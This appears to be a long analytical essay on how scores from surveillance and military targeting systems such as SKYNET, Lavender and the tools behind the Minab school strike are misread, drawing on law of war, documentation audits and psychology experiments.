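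Zaidan already had a number in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a US database of more than a million names, so the government had apparently labelled him before SKYNET scored him. The analysts seem to have assumed that he was a member of al-Qaeda and presented his high score as evidence that the classifier worked. If the label was wrong, the example they presented as a success was a false alarm. The slides don't establish that the NSA misread the resemblance as membership.

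### Did the scores select people for drone strikes?

Critics have linked SKYNET to American drone strikes in Pakistan. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 investigation by Ars Technica, a technology news site, that made this argument. The argument has some support. The Intercept reports that other leaked documents show the US identifying drone targets partly from metadata and phone tracking, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

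No published document shows that anyone was selected for a strike from a SKYNET score alone. The second set of slides lists the courier models as one tool among several and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates reports about a phone's travel. Popular Science reports that US drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms, and points out that the government evidently did not treat every match as a threat. Many of those deaths came before June 2012, when the analysts were still calling their results preliminary.

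This reply leaves open the more modest possibility that a high score brought someone to an analyst's attention and the analyst then read ordinary behaviour as suspicious. Human review prevents this only if the reviewer knows what the score measures, and the slides contain no evidence about what the analysts' colleagues took it to mean.

### What is Lavender reported to do?

The Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The fullest account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine article that relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

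By this account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives and then looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population. Abraham doesn't have a list of the features it used. He takes examples from a book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

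These features may have meant something different once the war began. In peacetime, a man who moved three times in a year might have been hiding, but in late 2023 such a man was probably fleeing the bombing. One of Abraham's sources warned that people in a war lose their phones or hand them to relatives, so the link between a number and its owner is also unreliable. It isn't known whether the developers adjusted for this.

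The training labels were also loose. A source who had worked with the data science team said "Hamas operative" was too broad a label, and that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry whom he didn't regard as militants. Another officer said that when the military broadened its definition of an operative, the system began returning police officers and civil defence workers.

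The Israeli military disputes the account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

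The denial and the testimony contradict each other about whether a prediction exists, but their claims about entries could both be true. The military says an entry does not mean someone is a lawful target, while the officers say they treated entries almost as if it did. If both are right, this would be a clear case of informational mismatch.

### Resemblance, membership or a lawful target

What a rating of 90 would justify depends on what it measures, and the published accounts leave that open.

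| What a rating of 90 might measure | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Resemblance: his phone use and contacts are much like those of the people in the training data | Finding out more about him |
| Membership: there is a 90% chance that he belongs to Hamas or Islamic Jihad | Finding out what he does there and whether he fights |
| Lawful targetability: there is a 90% chance that the law permits an attack on him | Trying to resolve the remaining doubt before any attack |

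The training method the officers describe would produce a rating that measures resemblance, but several of them spoke of it as the likelihood of membership. The rating could be both if it had been calibrated, but there is no record of anyone checking its calibration.

Abraham reports a cruder check, in which officers examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The military then approved sweeping use of the lists. The resulting 10% error rate is per marked person, which is more useful to someone deciding about a target than SKYNET's rate per phone. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 had no affiliation with Hamas.

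Not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter. Suppose officers check 1,000 people marked by Lavender and find that 900 are affiliated with Hamas, of whom 200 are police officers or civil defence workers. The error rate is then 10% for identifying affiliates and 30% for identifying fighters. Neither rate would apply if the threshold for marking people changed. Lowering it would add people who look less like the training data, and a larger share of them would probably be innocent.

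Officers had little opportunity to catch the errors. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage of the report in which one source says that staff were often a "rubber stamp" and would spend about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure he was male. If every militant is a man, this check removes only the women Lavender wrongly marked, so it catches few errors when nearly everyone on the list is male.

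Much of this was not misreading. One officer knowingly accepted the error rate, arguing that a junior militant did not justify the time a proper investigation would take. The best evidence of a misreading is the sources' statement that officers treated the output "as if it were a human decision". An intelligence officer who decides that someone is a target is supposed to consider what the person does and whether the law permits an attack. Even an accurate rating of resemblance does not include those judgments.

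The Gospel, a companion system, recommends buildings and other sites. After the 2021 Gaza war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the system's training data lacked examples of non-targets, because analysts had discarded intelligence on sites they had considered and rejected. This also makes resemblance hard to interpret, because a program trained without such examples can learn what past targets have in common, but not which of those features they share with ordinary buildings.

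### What does the law of war require?

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. Until 2023, the US Defense Department's law of war manual denied that the presumption was customary law. Under a revision that year, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

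A classifier's score can't by itself show that a commander has met the duty to verify a target. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives a man a 95% chance of being a fighter, and a drone already overhead could show within an hour whether he is carrying a weapon or driving an ambulance. If the commander attacks without looking, he has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The same would be true at 99%, because the law requires him to use the available means of reducing the doubt, however small it is.

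The presumption that a person is a civilian applies when doubt remains after checking, but the treaty sets no numerical threshold for that doubt. A literal reading would protect a person whenever any doubt remained, which would make attacks almost impossible in practice. Britain ratified the treaty with a statement that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains. A developer who sets a threshold at 90 makes a legal and moral judgment, perhaps without noticing, that a 10% chance that someone is a civilian is not substantial doubt.

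Even certainty that someone belongs to an armed group may not be enough to justify attacking them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that members of an armed group fighting a state lose their protection from attack only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting, so a cook or a recruiter would normally remain a civilian. The United States and some other states hold that membership itself can be enough. The same membership rating would therefore support an attack under this broader view but only further inquiry under the ICRC's.

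### Did AI cause the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. It killed more than 160 people, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. The US military was using Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and many early reports blamed AI for the choice of target.

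The evidence so far suggests that outdated data caused the mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The school's building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking, and officers at US Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources confirmed the main points to The Washington Post (2026). The legal site Just Security attributes the mistake to the agency's outdated coding of the target, and heise online reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

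On this account, the output was wrong because the record described a school as a military building. An officer who believed that record would have understood it as intended, so better interpretation of scores would not have helped, though a recent satellite image might have. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that recent images clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The institute also concludes from the early findings that the school was the direct target of a precision strike, not collateral damage from the attack on the base.

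According to a later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (July 2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. An entry with such an alert means that the building was military when last checked. An officer who took it to mean that the building was still military would have misread it, but someone who ignores a warning for expediency has probably understood it. If the sources are right, the main fault was a decision to proceed without checking, rather than a wrong output or a misreading.

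Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions required by Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 also lists schools among the buildings that attackers must presume to be civilian when in doubt.

AI may still have contributed indirectly, by increasing the number of targets that officers had to check. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications, and that the software helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Such a ranking would be easy to misread, because it estimates how much a target matters if the database describes it correctly. A high rank is no evidence that the description is up to date. An officer who took a high rank to mean that somebody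 had verified the target would be making a mistake much like the commander's at the perimeter. There is no evidence that anybody made this mistake in Minab, and whether a human verified the target at all became a central question in the inquiries.

Other recent cases also involve AI but do not show that anyone misread its output. In spring 2026, US special operations staff used AI to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when further investigation exposed the error. The officers had understood the report, but it was false. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used AI to analyse phone calls and help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians. The location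 was accurate enough to find him, so the objection is to the decision to attack despite the likely number of civilian deaths.

### What secrecy hides

Armed forces rarely disclose what an output measured or what its users took it to mean. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET, so nobody outside the government knows whether the programme moved beyond its experimental stage or what its users learned about the scores. The six officers' accounts of Lavender broadly agree and may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them against a manual, a test report or a record of a strike that shows the target's rating, because none of these is public. Four months after the Minab strike, campaigners were still calling on the US government to release the findings of its investigation.

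Zaidan sued the US government in 2017. He argued that because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, he must also be on the "Kill List", the informal name for the list of people the United States has approved for killing or capture (*Zaidan v. Trump*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The court rejected his claim in 2018 as too speculative. It was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is also on the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018).

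The court was right that the two lists are different, and it avoided confusing a suspicion with an approved target, the mistake Zaidan accused the government of making. But the ruling also shows how difficult such a case is to prove. Zaidan had a leaked slide with his name and photograph on it, and he still could not tell from it what the government had done with his score.

His fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, got further in court without any document to support his claim. He said he had narrowly survived five air attacks in Syria within three months, at least one involving a Hellfire missile from a drone, and the court found it plausible that the United States was targeting him. In *ZAIDAN et al v. TRUMP et al* (2019), Judge Rosemary Collyer asked what right could be more essential than due process before a government takes a life, but she dismissed his claim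 because the government had invoked its privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

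## Why do developers rarely say what an output means?

The two founding texts give different answers. Danks and London write in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that developers are "rarely able to fully specify" what their outputs mean in every context. UNIDIR follows that passage closely but claims only that developers "rarely specify" it. The change may be an accident of paraphrase, but the two claims call for different remedies. A rule that requires developers to define an output will produce guesswork if they can't define it, but could work well if they can and don't bother. Neither text offers evidence for its version, and each seems to be right about a different part of an output's meaning.

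### What developers cannot say

Nobody can observe criminality, hostile intent or ability directly, so developers train programs on something recorded, such as an arrest. UNIDIR gives an example from college admissions, where exam scores are used to measure ability. Applicants from poor families often score lower because they had less tutoring. A developer can say exactly which exam her program uses, but to say how far the score understates a particular applicant's ability, she would need a better measure of ability, and if she had one she wouldn't need the exam.

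The meaning of a score also changes with the population. UNIDIR points out that developers of an autonomous weapon with few training samples may have to build in an assumed base rate. They usually work far from the battlefield, where even a difference in the soil can degrade sensor readings. Suppose they assume that one vehicle in 20 is hostile, and the weapon gives a lorry a 0.60 probability of being hostile. In a valley where only one vehicle in 500 is hostile, correcting for the base rate reduces that probability to about 5%. The developers knew nothing about the valley, so they couldn't have put the 5% in the manual, but they could have included their assumption of one in 20, which an officer would need to make the correction.

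Learned models add a further difficulty because nobody writes the rule they follow. The programmer of a perimeter weapon knows what "inside" means because she typed in the coordinates. A learned classifier is instead trained by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels on the examples, and many different rules can fit those labels equally well. If every military lorry in the training photographs is green and every civilian lorry is white, a classifier that detects green lorries will do as well on similar photographs as one that detects military lorries, but it will mistake a farmer's green lorry for a military one. The developers can check for this confusion by adding photographs of green farm lorries, but they have no complete list of confusions to check for.

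A general-purpose model has no fixed output for its developer to define. If an analyst asks a large language model to rate buildings from 0 to 100 for military importance, the analyst creates the scale, and the developer may never see it. The developer can describe the model's training and warn against certain uses, but can't say what a 70 means, and the analyst may not know either.

### What developers could say but don't

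Developers still know something despite each of these obstacles. A company that trained a program to predict rearrest within two years can say so, even if its knowledge of crime is incomplete.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) suggest in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers document their models poorly for reasons including cost, competition, teams that don't talk to each other, and a lack of accountability. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them. Marketing probably matters too, since a buyer can easily compare two accuracy figures but not two definitions.

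According to UNIDIR, most developers treat their training data as proprietary and don't publish them. Secrecy is a reason to withhold the data, but it is a weaker reason not to say what an output means, because a competitor would learn very little from being told that a score predicts rearrest.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for leaving out what developers already know. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards, which are short documents describing a model's use and limits. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each.

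The evidence that documentation attracts users is mixed. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while a comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group, though Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect. A developer who saw these results might reasonably conclude that documentation doesn't bring in many users.

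### Undeclared consumers

Developers also don't always know who uses their models' outputs. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google describe "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its developers knowing. This can happen when a model writes its predictions to a shared file or log, and engineers on another team, short of time, find a convenient number there and use it in their own program.

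Suppose the monitoring system's identity team saves its uncertainty values in a shared file under the heading "score". Another team mistakes them for suspicion scores and has cameras follow everyone above 0.7. Later the identity team finds that its classifier is overconfident in poor light and corrects it, which raises the typical uncertainty for a pedestrian at dusk from 0.6 to 0.75. The classifier now does better on the identity team's tests, but the cameras follow almost everyone out at dusk, and the identity team doesn't know it caused this.

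Sculley and colleagues warn that such connections can also create hidden feedback loops. If the identity team retrains its classifier on the extra footage, the second team's misreading will affect which faces the classifier learns to recognise. Sculley and colleagues also criticise passing predictions between programs as plain numbers, without labelling what kind of quantity each one is.

A developer can't warn a reader she doesn't know about, but she can label the number and restrict access to the file. Access controls don't always stop people from copying numbers, as Chicago's officers did with risk scores. Sculley and colleagues write from experience and don't estimate how common undeclared consumers are.

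### What goes missing between teams

Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 people who had built or run working machine-learning systems. Their paper, *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), draws on these interviews. They asked for examples of mismatches, which are cases where a false assumption about part of a system caused trouble and sharing information could have prevented it. Two researchers read each passage of the transcripts independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

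The researchers identified 140 mismatches from the interviews and traced them to 232 pieces of missing information. The largest share, 36%, concerned the trained model. Within that share, 14% concerned how to interpret the model's output, or about 12 of the 232 pieces (5%). Engineers more often lacked test cases or technical specifications. The 5% may be too low, because missing specifications tend to cause failures that people notice and remember, while a program can misread a number for years without crashing.

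Sometimes the client never defined the question the model was supposed to answer. Lewis and colleagues found 34 examples of missing information about a model's task and purpose. One data scientist described a typical assignment as "hey, we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". A developer given that assignment has to invent a meaning for the output, and the client may have a different one in mind.

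The researchers then surveyed 31 practitioners, 15 of whom they had interviewed. The table shows how many rated each kind of information as important or very important for preventing mismatches.

| Information | Data scientists (16) | Software engineers (10) | Operations staff and others (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to interpret the model's output | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy and other test results | 16 | 8 | 5 |
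| Version of the training data | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 31 respondents, 30 thought that output interpretation mattered, but this is weak evidence because they rated nearly everything highly. All the data scientists thought test results mattered, and all the software engineers thought interpretation did. This fits the idea that the people who build models report what they care about, but the difference between the groups reflects the answers of only three people. The survey gives no sign that data scientists consider an output's meaning unimportant, so their silence about it probably has other causes.

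The study can't show how often developers are unable to define an output, because Lewis and colleagues excluded problems that sharing information would not have solved. The interviewees were also the researchers' own contacts, and most were data scientists.

### What model cards leave out

A widely used template for model cards has places for intended uses, out-of-scope uses and decision thresholds. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, compared 48 Hugging Face cards with this template. They chose long English cards from the 1,000 most popular models, with at most one per organisation, so the sample should show documentation at its best. All 48 cards described intended uses, but 14 didn't say who the intended users were, 19 named no out-of-scope uses, and 45 had nothing on decision thresholds. The last figure exaggerates the problem, because many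 of the models generate text, images or speech and have no threshold to report.

Other recent audits found similar gaps. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so even a developer who explains an output may put the explanation where few readers will look. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that a keyword check of 18 popular cards found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

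Machine-readable documentation is much worse. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to turn public information about 97,940 models into standard records. Of these records, 16.7% listed technical limitations, 0.22% had a meaningful description, and none stated an intended use. The missing intended uses are probably due more to the tool than to the developers, since every card in Toma and colleagues' sample described intended uses, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may affect which fields appear. But a program that relies on these records still won't find an intended use.

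It is hard to tell whether documentation has improved. In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found that 74.3% of 32,111 model cards had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on limitations. The 2026 figure for limitations is almost the same, but it was measured differently and covers only models with more than 100 downloads.

None of these audits measured how often a card defines its model's output. A card that describes a model as "for detecting suspicious behaviour in public places" gives its intended use but not what a score of 0.8 measures. Outsiders can rarely see the manuals for police and military systems, which may also be better or worse documented than popular public models.

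Toma and colleagues also had a language model write new cards from the files and papers that accompanied each model. The number of cards with no information on decision thresholds fell from 45 to 33. Some developers may have published this information elsewhere and left it out of the card, but the language model may also have invented some of it. When the researchers asked a language model only to rearrange the existing cards, it added unsupported material about intended users to 15 of the 48, usually by listing more of them. Automatic documentation could therefore fill a gap with a meaning that no developer intended.

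### Does a score measure what its name claims?

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that developers who name a score are making a claim about what it measures, and that they need to support that claim with evidence. Their argument draws on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social class. These researchers first define the concept, then choose observable data to represent it, and then test whether the resulting numbers behave as a measure of that concept should. Jacobs and Wallach think developers often skip the tests.

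The table applies some of their tests to an invented "threat score" calculated from phone records.

| Test | Question about the threat score |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does a man get a similar score next month if nothing relevant about him has changed? |
| Content validity | Do the phone records cover everything that "threat" is supposed to mean? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other trusted measures of threat? |
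| Discriminant validity | Does the score also rise for something else, such as working as a journalist? |
| Predictive validity | Do people with high scores go on to do what a threatening person would be expected to do? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people once officials start using the score? |

A high accuracy figure shows only that the program agrees with its labels, so it can't be used to answer these questions. If the journalist Ahmad Zaidan was telling the truth, SKYNET's courier score would probably have failed the test of discriminant validity. The analysts could have found this out by scoring the phones of a few dozen reporters.

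The tests weaken the excuse that threat is unobservable, because developers can still collect evidence about whether their score tracks it, and can choose a more modest name if it doesn't. But collecting that evidence takes far longer than the 40 minutes needed to write a model card. It also requires agreement on what "threat" means, which a police force and a civil liberties group may never reach. Jacobs and Wallach recognise that many such concepts are contested. One advantage of their approach is that developers have to state which meaning they chose, so others can object to it.

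### How much of the burden falls on users?

One reply is that no definition can be complete, so users have to do some of the interpreting. Even "arrest" may or may not include a man whom the police detained for an hour and released without charge. Users also know things that developers can't, such as the local base rate and what decision they are about to make.

Danks and London suggest that when developers can't remove a bias, the person or system that uses the output can compensate, for instance by not acting on that output alone. UNIDIR holds commanders responsible for knowing the contexts in which a weapon is meant to work.

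The argument works against anyone who demands a full definition for every context. It doesn't excuse a developer who leaves out what the program was trained to predict, because users can't correct for an error they don't know about. UNIDIR argues that users of reoffending scores failed to apply what they already knew about uneven policing, but a judge can apply that knowledge only if somebody has told her that the score predicts arrests.

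Buyers can get this information more easily than judges because they can ask before they pay. UNIDIR suggests that whoever acquires a weapon should require precise details of its training data and intended contexts, and then adapt the rules for using it. But a purchase contract covers only the vendor and the buyer, so it doesn't help another agency that later copies the score from a report.

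## Why do people and software misread outputs?

People may misunderstand an output even after being told what it means. Psychologists have tested how people use face searches, forensic statistics and uncertain forecasts, and participants made many mistakes. But many of these experiments measured how much people trust a machine rather than whether they understand it.

### Automation bias

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) explains that people show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output so heavily that it replaces their own judgment. Suppose two officers each arrest the top candidate from a face search, who has a score of 85. The first officer misreads the score as an 85% chance that the candidate is the culprit. The second understands that the score measures resemblance, but she trusts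 the program too much, assuming that it is rarely wrong, and doesn't check.

The two arrests look the same to an observer, but explaining the score would help only the first officer. An experimenter has to find out what people think the number means to tell the two errors apart, and most of the face recognition experiments below did not measure this.

### Can people check a face search?

Police often say that a human reviews the program's candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people do this. Participants saw a passport photograph beside eight candidates that commercial software had selected from more than a million passport photographs. They had to pick the matching face or say it wasn't there. Half the lists included the right person, in a photograph usually taken several years earlier.

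In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right 45% of the time when the photograph showed an adult and 39% when it showed a child. The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

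Someone who rejected every list of faces without looking would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. The officers' years of service made no difference to their accuracy. When the right face was on the list, the examiners missed it as often as everyone else, but they picked a wrong face less often. White and colleagues think the software makes the job harder, because a search of a huge database finds strangers who look very alike.

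These errors show why human review can fail to correct a misreading. They are not misreadings themselves, since the participants saw no scores and only had to compare faces. But a detective who takes a score of 85 for a probability can't rely on his own comparison of the faces to correct the mistake.

### How a label shifts judgment

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how a program's verdict affects the person reviewing it. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right half the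 time.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why people's answers might change. Let *H* be the share of matching pairs that people call the same person and *F* the share of non-matching pairs that they call the same person. Then

sensitivity *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion measures how alike two faces must look before people call them the same, so a lower criterion produces more "same" answers.

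| Label | Matching pairs called the same | Non-matching pairs called the same | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity, the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart, but they did shift the criterion, so volunteers who saw "same person" needed less resemblance to declare a match. Labels from a human had nearly the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted another person's identifications than a computer's. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions had more influence when the faces wore masks.

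It is debatable whether the volunteers did anything wrong. Someone who believes a source is usually right should lean towards its answer, and these labels were useless only because the researchers had designed them to be. The volunteers probably understood what "same person" meant.

In a more recent experiment, people had a reason to trust the system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, truthfully told 129 participants that a simulated system would judge 92.3% of 78 face pairs correctly. Participants first judged each pair on their own, then saw the system's answer and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the 92.3% they would have scored by copying the system every time.

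On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, while those who had felt certain switched 6.7% of the time. The same people trusted the system too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. The instructions had told them its true accuracy, so people can make both errors without misunderstanding how accurate the system is.

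### An alibi read as a criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people three candidates from a simulated search, none of whom was the robber in the submitted photograph. Each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers assigned at random. They told participants that a higher score meant the algorithm had found greater similarity. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate scored 98 as more like the robber (4.21 on average) than the one scored 84 (3.20).

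The scores did not affect whom participants identified. Among the 110 who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate. This is some evidence against the simplest misreading, because people who took the scores for probabilities of guilt should have favoured the man who scored 98. The three scores couldn't be the men's probabilities of being the one robber, since they add up to 272%. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the scores meant.

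The clearest misreading occurred in a second search, which used short biographies instead of scores. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, another had served in the coast guard, and the third had been in prison when the robbery took place. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, but 26% chose the man in prison, who could not have done it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but missed the date, which would mean they mistook an alibi for a criminal record.

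The participants were online volunteers and not very attentive, since only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-statement check at the end. Real investigators have more at stake but may not have much more training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

### What do jurors make of a likelihood ratio?

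Experiments on forensic statistics test understanding more directly, because some conclusions from a statistic are plainly wrong. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave undergraduates evidence that a suspect and a culprit shared a characteristic. Students who were told how common the characteristic was as a conditional probability made more errors in the prosecution's favour, while those given a percentage made more errors in the defence's favour.

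In Thompson and Newman (2015), *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, 541 people recruited online considered DNA and shoeprint evidence in a hypothetical trial. An expert stated its strength in one of three ways:

- a random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match
- a likelihood ratio
- a phrase that stands for a range of likelihood ratios, as in a British scale where "moderate support" means 10 to 100

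People's verdicts reflected the strength of DNA evidence in all three formats, but they reflected the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. People's beliefs about a type of evidence therefore affect how they interpret the number. A format that works for DNA may not work for a face search.

Two opposite mistakes were common. In the source probability error, a close relative of the prosecutor's fallacy, a juror mistakes the chance of a random match for the chance that the DNA came from somebody else. In the defence attorney's fallacy, a juror reasons that if one person in a million would match, more than 300 people in the United States would, and so dismisses the match as nearly worthless even though it has ruled out almost everyone else.

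A juror who gives evidence less weight than the expert's number suggests isn't necessarily confused, because she may also be allowing for mistakes in the laboratory. If *m* is the probability of a coincidental match and *e* the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports one, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is roughly

LR ≈ 1 / (*m* + *e*).

If *m* is one in a million and *e* is one in a thousand, the ratio falls from a million to about 1,000. When Thompson and Newman used each participant's own estimates to allow for laboratory errors, coincidences and planted evidence, participants gave DNA about the right weight but still undervalued shoeprints.

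In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert's testimony, which for some of them included an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. The researchers then divided each participant's odds after the testimony by their odds before it. Someone whose odds rise from 1:10 to 5:1, for example, has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 50, whatever ratio the expert stated.

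The explanation slightly increased the share of people whose ratio equalled the expert's, but it did not reduce the share whose answers were consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence of better understanding, though they considered whether something other than misunderstanding could have affected the answers. Few officers who receive a score will have an expert explain it to them in person.

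### Does showing uncertainty help?

UNIDIR's surveillance example depends on a more basic confusion between a system's uncertainty and the thing it is uncertain about. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a test of software for planning nurses' shifts. The software displayed a forecast along with its uncertainty, and one user asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" Such problems persisted even with a note explaining how to read the display. Of 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation, only five were positive.

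Other studies are more encouraging. In *Understanding Uncertainty* (2023), Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues asked 17 people without specialist training to think aloud while using decision software. Seeing how uncertain the software's predictions were made them slow down and rely on the predictions less. A study this small can suggest why showing uncertainty might help, but not how often it does. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 445 participants, who saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with its uncertainty. Seeing the uncertainty improved their decisions.

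These results don't necessarily conflict, because a warning can prompt a person to think harder even if they don't know what it measures. That may be enough when the person can also see and question the prediction the uncertainty applies to, but it is less likely to be enough when a surveillance operator sees only the uncertainty, under a heading such as "risk".

### Two programs that agree on a number

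Software can misread a number without anyone noticing, even though it can't be inattentive or biased towards a machine. Suppose one module of a surveillance system compares each passer-by with a wanted person and outputs its uncertainty as Shannon entropy. Because there are only two possible answers, the entropy always lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability.

A second module multiplies the number it receives by a threat weight, which depends on the place and is 10 outside an embassy. Its programmers expected the number to be the probability that this is the wanted person. Multiplying a probability by a measure of possible harm is a sensible way to set priorities. The module raises an alert when the product exceeds 5.

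| Person outside the embassy | Probability of being the wanted person | Uncertainty sent | Product the programmers intended | Product the module computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted man, in clear view | 0.97 | 0.19 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| A woman with a scarf over her face | 0.30 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| A man who looks nothing like him | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The system ignores the wanted man and raises an alert on the woman. It also gives the wanted man the same priority as the man who looks nothing like him, because the first module gives both the same confidence score.

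The software raises no error, because both modules accept a number between 0 and 1. The first team's tests pass because the entropy is correct, and the second team's pass if they use invented probabilities. An operator who expects criminals to hide their faces may even find the alerts convincing.

Checking the range of values would catch some versions of this mistake. If the first module compared each passer-by with eight equally likely residents, its entropy would be 3, which can't be a probability. But a programmer may well divide the entropy by its maximum so that it fits between 0 and 1, which would remove the only sign of the mistake.

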